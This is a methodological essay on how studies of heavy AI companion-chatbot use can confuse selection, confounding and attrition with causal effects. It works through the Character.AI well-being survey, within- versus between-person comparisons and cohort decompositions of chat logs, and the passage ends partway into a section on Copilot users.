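# Separating selection from causation in studies of heavy AI companionship use

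## Why heavy users differ from light users

AI companionship use means talking to a chatbot for company, emotional support or personal conversation. Some people do this on companion apps, which offer artificial characters to befriend or date. Others use general assistants such as ChatGPT, which they also ask for help with work.

Personal, reflective reliance, which is especially relevant here, is the habit of turning to a chatbot to think through one's own feelings, relationships and decisions. A woman who asks a chatbot whether she was unfair in a quarrel with her sister, and does the same with most things that trouble her, relies on it in this sense, while a neighbour who spends just as many hours getting help with code does not. Heavy use means only that someone spends more time, sends more messages or is active on more days than other users, above a cut-off that each study sets.

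People who use chatbots heavily also tend to use them in more personal ways, and some studies find that they are lonelier or have lower well-being than other people. These differences may have existed before the heavy use, because people choose how much to use a chatbot and whether to keep using it. Researchers call this selection. It is hard to rule out, so the differences alone don't show that heavy use caused them.

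### The Character.AI survey

One finding that needs explaining comes from a survey of 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, a service where people create chatbot characters and talk to them or to characters made by other users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. All were native English speakers in the United States who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked with at least three of its chatbots. About half had used it for over a year.

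The outcome was a well-being score, the average of six questions on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. The team measured companionship use in three ways. Participants named their main reason for using the chatbots, and 11.8% chose companionship. They also briefly described their relationship with the chatbots in their own words, and 51.0% used terms like "friend" or "partner". Finally, 237 people donated their chat histories, and the team used a language model to work out what share of each person's sessions was companionship.

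On all three measures, more companionship use went with lower well-being. The coefficients below come from regressions that control for age, gender, relationship status, length of use and intensity of use, except that the disclosure models omit intensity. The interaction terms in the last two columns show how much the link between companionship use and well-being changes as people use the chatbots more intensively or disclose more to them.

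| Measure of companionship use | Link with well-being | Shift with intensity | Shift with self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Own description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated chat sessions | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | no estimate |

The coefficients of −0.31 for intensity and −0.38 for disclosure are the changes in the well-being gap between companionship users and everyone else for each one-unit increase, not the size of the gap among intensive or highly disclosing users. In the model with the intensity interaction, the gap is −0.40 at average intensity, −0.71 (−0.40 − 0.31) one unit higher on the intensity scale, and −0.09 one unit lower.

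In the same model, more intensive use goes with higher well-being among people who came to Character.AI for something other than companionship (0.30 per unit of intensity). Among those who came for companionship, well-being barely changes with intensity (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The gap between the two groups therefore widens with intensity because the intensive users who came for other reasons report feeling better. However, companionship users who confide more do report lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 per unit of disclosure).

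Both shifts are clear only with the first measure, and only about 130 people gave companionship as their main reason. The overall link between companionship use and lower well-being is better supported because it appears with all three measures.

The way the questionnaire measures intensity and well-being also affects how the results can be interpreted. "Intensity" is an average of seven items, only one of which is about time. Others cover whether people are proud to say they use the chatbots, or would be sorry to lose them. The study sets no cut-off for heavy use, and someone can score high without spending an unusual number of hours with a chatbot. The well-being score includes loneliness, social support and belonging. Someone who turns to a chatbot for company because they have few friends will therefore tend to score low on half of the well-being items before the chatbot has had any effect.

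### What could produce the pattern

The explanation that worries people is that use changes the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a chatbot for companionship may get into the habit of turning to it instead of to other people, whose company is good for well-being. The survey results are consistent with this explanation, but also with many others.

People with lower well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to use it intensively. The same researchers offer this alternative, and their data give it some support. Participants with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason and disclosed more to the chatbots, but they did not use them more intensively. Psychologists call it social compensation when people who lack one source of company look for another. Selection could also explain reflective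 reliance. A person who has always kept a diary and talked every decision over with friends will probably talk it over with a chatbot too, and will look very reliant in a survey without having changed.

Selection can make a chatbot look harmful even when it helps its users. Suppose people who come to a chatbot for company start out 0.8 points below other users in well-being, and the chatbot raises their well-being by 0.3 points. A survey taken afterwards would show them 0.5 points below other users, roughly the gap in the Character.AI survey, and a careless reader would conclude that the chatbot made them unhappy.

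A third factor, called a confounder, may also drive both use and well-being, with neither affecting the other. Some confounders are stable, like a lifelong tendency to worry, and others are temporary, like a divorce or a spell of unemployment. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a model that accounts for about half of the variation in their loneliness. In that model, usage did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a disposition to anxiety and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use were among the factors that mattered. This was also a one-off survey, so it cannot establish causation, but it makes a simple link from hours to loneliness look less likely.

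The published models only partly show how much of the Character.AI finding disappears after accounting for social networks. The coefficient for companionship as the main reason is −0.48 without network size and −0.22 with it. But the model that includes network size also leaves out intensity, so some of the drop may be unrelated to friends and relatives.

Use and well-being may also affect each other. Slater (2007) introduced media researchers' standard account of this process in *Reinforcing Spirals*. *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics* (Thomas, Shehata and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which media use affects a person's later attitudes or behaviour, which in turn affect how much of the medium the person seeks out. The model allows for three courses. In a positive feedback loop, media use and the attitudes or behaviour both increase, though only for limited periods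 and usually after some trigger. In maintenance, the two keep reinforcing each other but stay at a steady level, high or low, for instance because there is no room left to rise. In homeostasis, the influences are weak and people drift back to their usual level.

With chatbots, a feedback loop might begin when someone lonely after a breakup starts talking to one at night. They see friends less, get lonelier and talk to it more. After some months, both their use and their loneliness level off. A survey at that point could not distinguish this person from a heavy user who was equally lonely two years earlier and whom the chatbot never affected. There is some evidence for influence in both directions. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults, found one direction with one measure and the other direction with another.

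In the published models of the Character.AI survey, more intense companion use went with higher well-being, most strongly among people with small social networks. The link between companionship use and well-being did not depend meaningfully on network size. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own article about the survey, instead says that intense use among people with small networks went with poor well-being. It also warns of a "vicious circle", the hypothesis that isolated people use companions intensely and lose human contact as a result.

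Finally, the pattern may come from who is in the sample. Anyone who tried Character.AI for two weeks and gave up could not take part in the survey. The remaining users look better off than the full group would if people quit because it made them miserable, and worse off if people quit because they had made friends and no longer needed it. This is a composition effect, in which the average shifts although no individual has changed. Heavy users are particularly exposed to it because they tend to stay. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later follow-up of Character.AI users, found that more intensive users were more likely to still be using it about a year later (odds ratio 1.95), although only 439 of the original 1,182 participants responded.

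Dropout can even create a correlation that did not exist among the people who first signed up. Suppose that people who love role-play or are lonely keep using the service, while those who are neither tend to leave. Among the people who remain, anyone who is not lonely probably loves role-play, so the two traits become negatively correlated even though they were unrelated at the start. This might partly explain why intensive use was associated with higher well-being among people who did not come for companionship. The survey has no data on the people who left, so it cannot be used to test this explanation.

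The donated chats raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Other things being equal, participants with lower well-being or lower intensity scores were more likely to donate. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to adjust the main result. This correction is reliable only if the model of who donates is accurate.

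### Comparing people and following one person

Most of these explanations are easier to handle if we separate two comparisons that a single coefficient often mixes. A between-person difference is how people with higher average use differ from those with lower average use. A within-person change is how one person differs from their own average when they use more or less than usual.

Take three people who report their weekly hours with a chatbot, and a reliance score, for three weeks.

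| Person | Hours in weeks 1, 2, 3 | Reliance score in weeks 1, 2, 3 | Average hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

The pooled slope, from a regression line through all nine points regardless of person, is 0.9, so an extra hour goes with 0.9 more points of reliance. A line through the three personal averages has a slope of exactly 1. The within-person slope is 0, because each person's hours rose by one each week while their reliance stayed the same.

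The pooled slope is a weighted average of the other two, and the weight is the share of the variation in hours that lies between people. The squared distances of the nine hour values from their overall mean of 5 add up to 60. Differences between the three personal averages account for 54 of this and week-to-week movement for 6. So the pooled slope is

(54/60) × 1 + (6/60) × 0 = 0.9.

Because people usually differ from each other much more than they change over a few weeks, a pooled slope is often close to the between-person slope. It can even have the opposite sign from the slope within each person. If we change the scores so that each person's reliance *falls* by one point for every extra hour, with A scoring 3, 2, 1, B scoring 6, 5, 4 and C scoring 9, 8, 7, the pooled slope is still positive, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Reading that as the effect of an extra hour's use would get the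 direction wrong for every person in the data.

The between-person slope of 1 means that, in this group, someone who averages an hour more use than another person will score about a point higher on reliance. This is useful for guessing who relies on a chatbot most, but it doesn't explain why people differ. C may already have been someone who thinks everything through in conversation before ever using a chatbot, or may have started out like A and become reliant over two years of heavy use before week 1.

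That second possibility is also why a within-person slope of 0 does not rule out an effect of the chatbot on reliance. The slope means that in these three weeks, people's reliance stayed the same when they used the chatbot an hour more than usual. If reliance builds up over months, three weeks of data will miss it, and a two-hour range of use may be too small to show an effect.

Within-person comparisons are useful because each person serves as their own control. A person's temperament, upbringing and circle of friends are much the same in week 3 as in week 1, so they cannot explain a difference between those weeks, but things that change from week to week still can. A bad week at work, for example, could increase both the hours someone spends with an AI companion and their reliance on it, so even a clear within-person link may be misleading.

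Some studies find a link when they compare different people but not when they follow changes within one person, and others find the opposite. Thomas and colleagues describe research by Baumgartner and co-workers on teenagers who use several media at once. Teenagers who did this more over the whole study had more attention problems, but a rise in one teenager's multitasking did not predict later attention problems in that teenager, nor did a rise in attention problems predict later multitasking. In *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, the link appeared within people instead. People who opened fewer different apps than they usually did tended to report more loss of interest, a symptom of depression, while people who habitually used fewer apps than others showed no such tendency. *Age Trajectories of Perceptual Speed and Loneliness* makes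 the same distinction by comparing a lonely person who has poor cognitive functioning with a person who has neither problem. The difference between them does not imply that either would think less well on becoming lonely.

Everyone in the Character.AI survey answered only once, so every coefficient in it, including the −0.48, describes differences between people, not changes in the same person over time. The control variables make these comparisons between people fairer by accounting for age, gender, relationship status and length of use. They do not adjust for what the questionnaire left out, such as how lonely each person was before first opening the app.

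## Stating the causal question and measuring its parts

"Does heavy use cause reliance?" can mean several different questions. It may be about a student who installed a companion app this week, or about a man who has talked to the same character every night for two years and wonders whether to cut down. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), a methods paper in sociology, argues that researchers should define their estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, before they choose a statistical model. Here, that means specifying which change in use they are studying, for whom, over what period, and on what outcome.

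The paper separates the theoretical estimand, which can be defined without reference to any statistical model, from the empirical estimand, which is informative about the theoretical one only under certain assumptions. The −0.48 in the Character.AI survey estimates an empirical estimand, the difference in well-being between people who came for companionship and otherwise similar people who came for something else. That difference would also be the effect of companionship use if the two groups would have had the same average well-being without the chatbots, but the survey does not show this.

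### New adopters and established users

Let Y(60) be the reliance score a person would have after three months of using a chatbot for 60 minutes a day, and Y(10) the score the same person would have after three months at 10 minutes a day. The effect on that person is Y(60) − Y(10). Nobody can observe this difference because the person experiences only one of the two conditions, so studies estimate its average over a group. The baseline is 10 minutes rather than zero because people who never use a chatbot cannot rely on one, so comparing users with non-users would appear to show an effect on reliance regardless of how chatbots affect people.

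Here are two versions of the question, with the group and its history as the only real difference.

| | New adopters | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Adults about to start talking to a chatbot for company | Adults who have done so for a year or more, for about an hour a day |
| Change in use | An hour a day | Carrying on at an hour a day |
| Compared with | Ten minutes a day | Cutting down to ten minutes a day |
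| Period | Three months | Three months |
| Outcome | Reliance score after two further weeks of unrestricted use | The same |

The two unrestricted weeks are there because someone limited to ten minutes a day has little time to discuss decisions with a chatbot. Their score would fall during the restriction even if they wanted to consult it as much as ever.

The effect of heavy use can easily differ between new adopters and established users. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new adopters are prone to reliance. At an hour a day, their scores rise by 3 points in three months, while the other 80 people's scores stay the same. At ten minutes a day, nobody's score changes. The effect among new adopters is 20 × 3 / 100 = 0.6 points. A year later, all 20 prone users still use the chatbot, but only 20 of the others do. If cutting down returns the prone users' scores to their starting level, the effect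 among these 40 established users is 20 × 3 / 40 = 1.5 points. If the habit has become fixed and cutting down doesn't change their scores, the effect is 0.

Medical researchers have misjudged a treatment's effect by including people who were already using it. An observational study found less coronary heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy than among women who did not, but a later randomised trial found more among women assigned to start the therapy. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were starting the therapy with women who were not, they also found a higher risk. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, explain that the original analysis included women already on the therapy, who were less likely to be susceptible to its harms. They call this prevalent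 user bias. In studies of chatbots and reliance, the bias may run the other way, because people who come to rely on a chatbot have a reason to keep using it.

Their remedy is to describe the randomised trial that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then copy it as closely as the data allow. Eligibility, assignment to a level of use and the start of follow-up should all happen at the same time. For new adopters, this means including only people with no companionship use for a set period beforehand. The Character.AI survey required more than a month of use, so its data cannot show the effect of starting, however well they are analysed. Studying established users is also reasonable, since they may well want to know whether to cut down, but the results should not be presented as the effect of starting.

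A related error is to define heavy users by what they do later. If a study defines heavy users as people who log 100 hours in their first six months, every heavy user must have stayed long enough to reach 100 hours. Someone who used the app for three hours a day, became distressed in week three and deleted it would be counted as a light user, and their distress would be recorded as an outcome of light use.

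An amount of use, such as "an hour a day", only partly defines the causal question. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, point out that the effect of a psychological variable may depend on what changed it. An hour with a chatbot may have a different effect if it replaces television than if it replaces phone calls to a friend, and people who choose to cut down may fare differently from people whose app locks them out. A study should therefore say how use would change and, if it can, what would fill the time.

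The effect also depends on the period studied. Talking to a chatbot tonight might make someone more likely to consult it tomorrow, but that effect might not build up over a year. Researchers can establish the short-term effect by randomising what people do from day to day, but Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025), in *Experiments in Daily Life*, show that such effects do not always lead to lasting differences between people. More frequent questionnaires do not necessarily help. Rohrer and Murayama warn that asking people about their mood a hundred times a day may change it.

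### What comparing people with themselves can settle

Rohrer and Murayama argue that the distinction between within-person and between-person results is useful but does not determine whether a result is causal, though psychologists often treat within-person results as closer to causal. A trial that randomly assigns people to an hour or ten minutes of use a day and measures each person once estimates an average causal effect, even though it compares different people. Without randomisation, a study may fail to estimate a causal effect even if it follows the same people for months.

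The reason is easiest to see in a simple model. Let person *i*'s reliance in month *t* be

R*ᵢₜ* = a*ᵢ* + bH*ᵢₜ* + cE*ᵢₜ* + error,

where H is hours of use, E is an event such as a break-up, and a*ᵢ* stands for everything stable about the person. Subtracting each person's own average from every term removes a*ᵢ*, because a constant equals its own average. Stable traits therefore drop out even if nobody measured them, provided that their influence stays the same throughout the study, but E remains. If a break-up raises both hours and reliance, and the analysis leaves it out, b absorbs some of its influence.

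Take one person over six months, with a break-up in month 4.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (break-up) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Reliance score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The averages are 5 hours and 3.5 points. The products of each month's two deviations from these averages sum to 15, and the squared deviations in hours sum to 34, so the within-person slope is 15/34 = 0.44 points per extra hour. Nearly all of this comes from month 4. In the other five months, reliance stays at 3 whether the person spends three hours or five, and a regression that controls for the break-up gives a slope of 0.

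That doesn't prove that use had no effect. Perhaps the break-up left the person with empty evenings, they spent those evenings talking to the chatbot, and ten hours a week of this made them reliant on it. The numbers would be identical. To tell the two explanations apart, a study needs people who went through a break-up without using a chatbot more, and people whose use jumped for some unrelated reason.

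Measuring use before reliance may not be enough to show that use causes reliance. Suppose the break-up raises use at once, in March, while the habit of taking decisions to the chatbot grows more slowly, as the person faces choices they used to discuss with their partner. Hours of use in March will then predict reliance in April, even after adjusting for reliance in March, although the hours did not cause it. Rohrer and Murayama make the same point using parties, which make people talkative that night but may keep them happy for days.

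A within-person link may also reflect reverse causation, because someone who has come to rely on a chatbot will spend more time with it. The simplest within-person models assume that past reliance does not affect later use, and a feedback loop would violate that assumption. Random-intercept cross-lagged models allow for influence in both directions but require other assumptions. All of these estimates draw on people whose use changed during the study, so someone who spent two hours a day with a chatbot throughout contributes nothing to the within-person slope.

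Rohrer and Murayama nevertheless favour collecting such data, because removing stable confounders usually makes an estimate less wrong than one from a one-off survey. Each questionnaire in a chatbot study should therefore ask about separations, bereavements, job losses and moves, and when they happened.

### When to adjust for another variable

Adjusting for the break-up makes sense if it came first and increased both chatbot use and reliance. But in the supplement to the Character.AI survey, Zhang and colleagues report that one participant described a partner who grew jealous of their flirting with chatbots, which led to an argument, and that another no longer talked to their husband. If chatbot use helps to end a relationship, and the break-up makes the person more reliant on the chatbot, the break-up is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. Adjusting for it then removes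 part of the effect the study set out to measure.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, classify control variables by drawing which variables affect which. Adjusting for a common cause of use and outcome removes bias, but adjusting for a mediator blocks the effect being estimated. Adjusting for a consequence of the outcome, such as paying for a subscription because one has become reliant, generally also distorts the estimate.

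A less obvious mistake is to adjust for a collider, a variable that is affected by both use and some hidden cause of reliance. Suppose friends tell people to cut down either because they spend long hours with a chatbot or because they visibly lean on others for everything. Among people who get this advice, those with short hours will mostly be people who lean on others, and they are also likely to rely on a chatbot. Adjusting for the advice therefore makes hours look less connected with reliance than they are. Adjusting only for variables measured before the change in use avoids many of these mistakes, though Cinelli and colleagues give examples where even an earlier variable adds bias.

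The right choice is unclear in the twelve-month follow-up of Character.AI users. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and that people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). With in-person time in the model, the remaining link between intensity and well-being was −0.06 and no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link. But a coefficient can lose significance without shrinking much, and theirs suggest a smaller role, because the path through in-person contact is −0.02 out of a total of about −0.08, or roughly a quarter.

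The choice between the two estimates depends on whether in-person contact is a mediator or a confounder. If chatbots displace friends, it is a mediator, and −0.08 is the better estimate of the total effect, other confounding aside. If people turn to chatbots because they already have little company, for example after moving to a new town, it is a confounder, and −0.06 is better. The study measured in-person time only at follow-up, together with intensity and well-being, so its data cannot show which is true. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* recommends that researchers propose and defend a causal structure before choosing what to adjust for, and warns that a bad choice can make an estimate more biased than no adjustment would.

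### How a scale of use can contain reliance

All this assumes that studies measure use and reliance separately. The seven-item intensity score in the Character.AI survey comes from the Chatbot Intensity Scale, which the team adapted from a scale for Facebook users.

| Item, in paraphrase | Answers | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chatbots one feels comfortable discussing private matters with | 1 (none) to 6 (nine or more) | 2.89 |
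| Time per day on Character.AI in the past week | 1 (under 10 minutes) to 6 (over 3 hours) | 2.75 |
| Talking to chatbots is part of one's everyday activity | 1 to 7 (agreement) | 4.57 |
| Proud to tell people about using them | 1 to 7 | 4.10 |
| Chatbots have become part of one's daily routine | 1 to 7 | 4.51 |
| Feels out of touch after a while without them | 1 to 7 | 3.59 |
| Would be sorry if they were no longer available | 1 to 7 | 5.01 |

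Feeling out of touch without chatbots is close to what most people mean by depending on them, and the item on private matters is close to personal, reflective reliance. A correlation between this scale and a reliance questionnaire would therefore be partly due to both measuring reliance.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. The scale's reliability is 0.86 (Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how closely the items agree), and for seven standardised items that implies an average correlation of about 0.47 between them. Suppose the items on private matters and feeling out of touch each correlate at 0.5 with a reliance score, and the other five, including time, do not correlate with it at all. The whole scale then correlates with reliance at

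(2 × 0.5) / √(7 + 42 × 0.47) ≈ 0.19.

A researcher could publish that as evidence that heavy users are more reliant, although time spent has nothing to do with it.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the items measure more than one thing. A model with separate factors for behaviour and attitude fitted slightly better than a model with one, but the two factors correlated at 0.88 and the main results were the same either way, so the team kept a single score. That score is a sensible way to describe how engaged people are, but it is poorly suited to testing whether time spent leads to attachment, because it combines the two. For that question, the time item should be used on its own and the attachment items should be treated as outcomes.

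The survey's self-disclosure scale needs similar care. Its seven items measure whether people find it easier or less embarrassing to share personal information with a chatbot, not how much they tell it or how often they consult it about a decision.

### Self-reported and logged time

The time item's top band begins at three hours a day, so someone who goes from four hours to eight stays in the same band. People are also bad at estimating their screen time. *Lonely individuals show distinct patterns of social media engagement* (Wang, Aledavood and Kulshrestha, 2025) cites earlier findings that fewer than 10% of estimates fall within 5% of the logged figure, and that some people overestimate by more than 60%.

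If these errors were random, they would mostly weaken a link between use and reliance. They are more dangerous if they depend on the outcome, reliance. For example, two people might each spend an hour a day with a chatbot, but the one who worries about the habit reports 96 minutes, a 60% overestimate, while the other reports 60. With enough pairs like this, reliant people will look like heavier users even though their hours are the same.

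Wang and colleagues recorded which apps and websites 589 participants on phones and 851 on desktop computers visited, when and for how long, over six months, and gave them a loneliness questionnaire every month. More time on social media was associated with more loneliness on both devices, after adjusting for total time online. On desktops, lonely people had more sessions a day than people who were not lonely (3.72 against 3.11), but their sessions were shorter. On phones, the timing and length of sessions did not differ significantly between the two groups. A study that defined heavy use by session length would have classed many lonely desktop users as light users.

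These results concern social media, and their coefficients should not be applied to chatbots. The method transfers only in part, because a log of this kind shows that someone had ChatGPT open for 50 minutes, but not whether they were fixing a spreadsheet or talking about their mother. Exported conversations can show the difference. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Character.AI survey, reports that 92.9% of the people who donated chats had at least one companionship conversation, although only 11.8% of all participants named companionship as their main reason for use. The preprint also reports 47.8% for donors who had not named companionship, which is hard to reconcile with 92.9% unless most donors had named it. Either figure suggests that asking for a single main reason misses a lot of companionship use.

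### Reliance, emotional dependence and problematic use

Studies often use these terms loosely, but they describe separate conditions, and a person can have any one without the others. Someone who talks most decisions over with a chatbot, but isn't bothered when the service is down for a week, is reliant in the personal, reflective sense. Someone who feels anxious or bereft during that week is emotionally dependent, even if their chats are mostly role-play. Problematic use means that the person has lost control of their use and, for instance, tries to stop and fails, or neglects work and sleep.

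The survey of 404 companion chatbot users in *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) shows why the distinction matters. Participants had used such chatbots weekly for at least a month, and the survey measured problematic use with a questionnaire adapted from one on problematic internet use. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness (a correlation of 0.10, or about 1% of the variation), while frequency of use had no significant association with loneliness. Problematic use correlated more strongly with both session length (0.30) and frequency (0.34).

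In the full regression, the standardised coefficients were:

| Predictor | Link with loneliness |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.358 |
| Size of social network | −0.316 |
| Problematic chatbot use | 0.166 |
| Agreeableness | −0.147 |
| Session length | 0.060 (not significant) |

This is the basis for the finding that usage does not "directly" predict loneliness. The word "directly" matters because Liu and colleagues treat problematic use as a mediator, so that longer sessions give more opportunity for problematic use, which in turn increases loneliness. If they are right, the 0.060 excludes that path by design. They estimate the path separately at 0.018, and the sum is still small. But causation could equally run the other way, with lonely people losing control of their use and staying on longer. The researchers also chose the final set of variables partly by dropping those that contributed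 little to the model's fit, which doesn't show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator.

In the same survey, problematic use and loneliness did not always go together. The team sorted participants into seven profiles. One group, 18% of the sample, had long sessions and high problematic use but below-average loneliness. Another, 14% of the sample, scored about as high on problematic use but had only average amounts of use and was very lonely. The profiles are a convenient description and probably not natural types, because they overlap so much that the usual measure of separation was slightly below zero (−0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1). Even so, they make it hard to justify using hours, problematic use or loneliness as a stand-in for either of the others.

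None of the scales in that survey directly measures personal, reflective reliance. A study of such reliance would need its own questions, such as how many of their last five personal decisions people discussed with a chatbot, and how many with another person. Questions about distress when the chatbot is unavailable and about failed attempts to cut down should be scored separately. Data on time spent and messages sent should come from logs where people agree to share them.

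## Using chat logs to see whether users change or different users arrive

The share of a chatbot's conversations that are about personal matters might rise from 10% to 18% in six months because users open up as they get used to the chatbot. The share could also rise because new users discuss personal matters from their first day, or because people who only wanted help with spreadsheets leave. Researchers can often tell these explanations apart because chat logs record the account and date of every conversation.

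### Splitting a trend into its parts

Suppose everyone who uses a chatbot uses it equally often. In January it has 100 users, and 10% of their conversations are personal. In July, the share among those same 100 people is 11%. Another 100 people have joined, and 25% of their conversations are personal. The overall share is now (11 + 25)/2 = 18%, a rise of 8 percentage points. Without the newcomers it would have risen by 1 point, so only 1 of the 8 points is change within people.

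Economists have a similar problem with industries, whose average productivity rises when firms improve but also when good firms open or poor ones close. Melitz and Polanec (2014), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, split the change in such an average into three parts. Applied to chatbot users, their formula is

change = (S₂ − S₁) + e(E₂ − S₂) + x(S₁ − X₁).

S₁ and S₂ are the continuing users' averages at the start and the end, E₂ is the newcomers' average at the end, and X₁ is the leavers' average at the start. The weights are e, the newcomers' share of all conversations at the end, and x, the leavers' share at the start. In the example, nobody leaves, so the change is 1 + 0.5 × (25 − 11) = 8.

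Now suppose that 25 of the original 100 people leave, and that they rarely discussed anything personal.

| Group | People in January | Personal share | People in July | Personal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing users | 75 | 12% | 75 | 13% |
| Leavers | 25 | 4% | 0 | – |
| Newcomers | 0 | – | 75 | 25% |
| Everyone | 100 | 10% | 150 | 19% |

The 9-point rise consists of 1 point of change within people, 0.5 × (25 − 13) = 6 points from arrivals and 0.25 × (12 − 4) = 2 points from departures. An analyst who compared everyone in January (10%) with the older accounts in July (13%) would report that people had changed by 3 points, but 2 of those points would be due to departures.

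The split depends on what each group is compared with. Some older methods compare all groups with one reference level. In the first example, using the January average of 10% as that level attributes 0.5 points of the change to continuing users, while using the midpoint of 14% attributes 2.5 points to them. Melitz and Polanec's method attributes 1 point to them, which is the quantity we want here, the change that would have occurred if nobody had joined or left.

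Even so, the 1 point is an average. Half of the continuing users might have gone up by 12 points and the other half down by 10. Some of the newcomers' 7 points may also come from people who changed after joining, because someone who joined in February at 10% and reached 25% by July counts as a newcomer. To find such changes, researchers need to follow each person from their first conversation.

The result also depends on whether the average counts people or conversations equally. Take two users with 100 conversations each, one with a personal share of 5% and the other 15%. If the second user goes up to 300 conversations, the personal share of all conversations rises from 10% to 12.5%, although neither user's own share has changed. A user's personal share can also rise without any increase in personal conversations. Someone who has two personal conversations a month and cuts their work conversations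 from 18 to 8 goes from 10% to 20% personal.

Changes in who uses a site can make the overall average move in the opposite direction from individual users' behaviour. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, analysed more than a billion Reddit comments. The average comment became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014, even though people who joined in 2008 wrote comments that were 16% longer by 2014, and those who joined in 2010 wrote 11% longer ones. The overall average fell because later joiners wrote shorter comments and there were far more of them.

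Average activity can also rise because light users leave. On Reddit, people who had been on the site longer posted more per month on average. But when Barbosa and colleagues grouped people by how long they eventually stayed, they found that those who stayed longest had posted more from the beginning and did not post more as time went on. A chatbot company that plots messages per active user against months since signup could likewise mistake the departure of light users for growing attachment.

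### Length of membership, calendar time and joining date

Grouping users by joining date helps, but it does not separate all the possible causes. People's behaviour may depend on how long they have used the chatbot, on the calendar date (because a new model or a price change affects everyone at once) and on when they joined (because early adopters differ from later ones). Any two of these determine the third, because time since joining equals the calendar date minus the joining date. Demographers have the same problem with age, year and year of birth, and Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, review decades of attempts to solve it.

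A chatbot's logs could show three steady patterns. Users who joined at the same time become 4 points more personal each year. In any given month, users who joined a year earlier than others are 6 points less personal. Each year's newcomers start 10 points higher than the previous year's. At least three explanations fit these patterns exactly.

| Explanation | A year more of membership | A year later in calendar time | Joining a year later |
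|---|---|---|---|
| People open up with experience | +4 | 0 | +10 |
| The service changes for everyone | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| People cool off, but the service changes | −2 | +6 | +4 |

Following one group of joiners shows only the sum of the first two columns, which is 4 in every row. A snapshot of one month shows the first column minus the third, which is −6 in every row. More users or more years of data won't show which row is right, because all of them would produce the same logs.

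Fosse and Winship point out that this problem affects only the straight-line part of each trend. If personal use jumps in the same week for new and old members alike, something happened that week. If every group of joiners rises steeply in its first month and then levels off, whatever the date, early experience with the chatbot is a better explanation. Assumptions can also narrow the range. A researcher who can defend the claim that longer membership never makes people less personal can rule out the last row and conclude that calendar time adds at most 4 points a year. Recording suspected causes directly, such as which model answered each message, also helps.

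Studies often use data from a single short period because such data are cheap to collect. Anthropic's March 2026 report on how people use its chatbot Claude analysed conversations from one week in February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had 10% fewer personal conversations than newer users. Personal matters accounted for 38% of conversations among people who had joined a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. People may lose interest in talking to Claude about their own lives, or recent joiners may have been more inclined to do so from the start. Anthropic cautions that long-standing users chose to join early and may differ in stable ways, for instance because many are programmers, and that the data exclude people who signed up a year earlier but have since left.

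Other figures in the same report support the explanation that newcomers are different. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the personal share of conversations rose from 35% to 42%, while a growing number of signups brought in more casual users. Part of that rise is probably due to coursework falling from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. If coursework had shrunk that much and nothing else had changed, the personal share would still have risen to 38%. The report's "personal" category is also broad, and Anthropic attributes its growth to queries about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance.

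On ChatGPT, more than two thirds of the increase in non-work messages between mid-2024 and mid-2025 occurred within groups of existing users who had signed up at the same time. This comes closer to measuring change within individuals, but a group's mix of messages also shifts when members who mostly used ChatGPT for work leave. Non-work messages are also not necessarily reflective. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection.

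### Following new Copilot users from the start

The most direct way to check whether people change is to compare the start of each person's chat history with its end. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The data did not mark anyone's first conversation, so they excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March and treated people who first appeared between April and September as new users.

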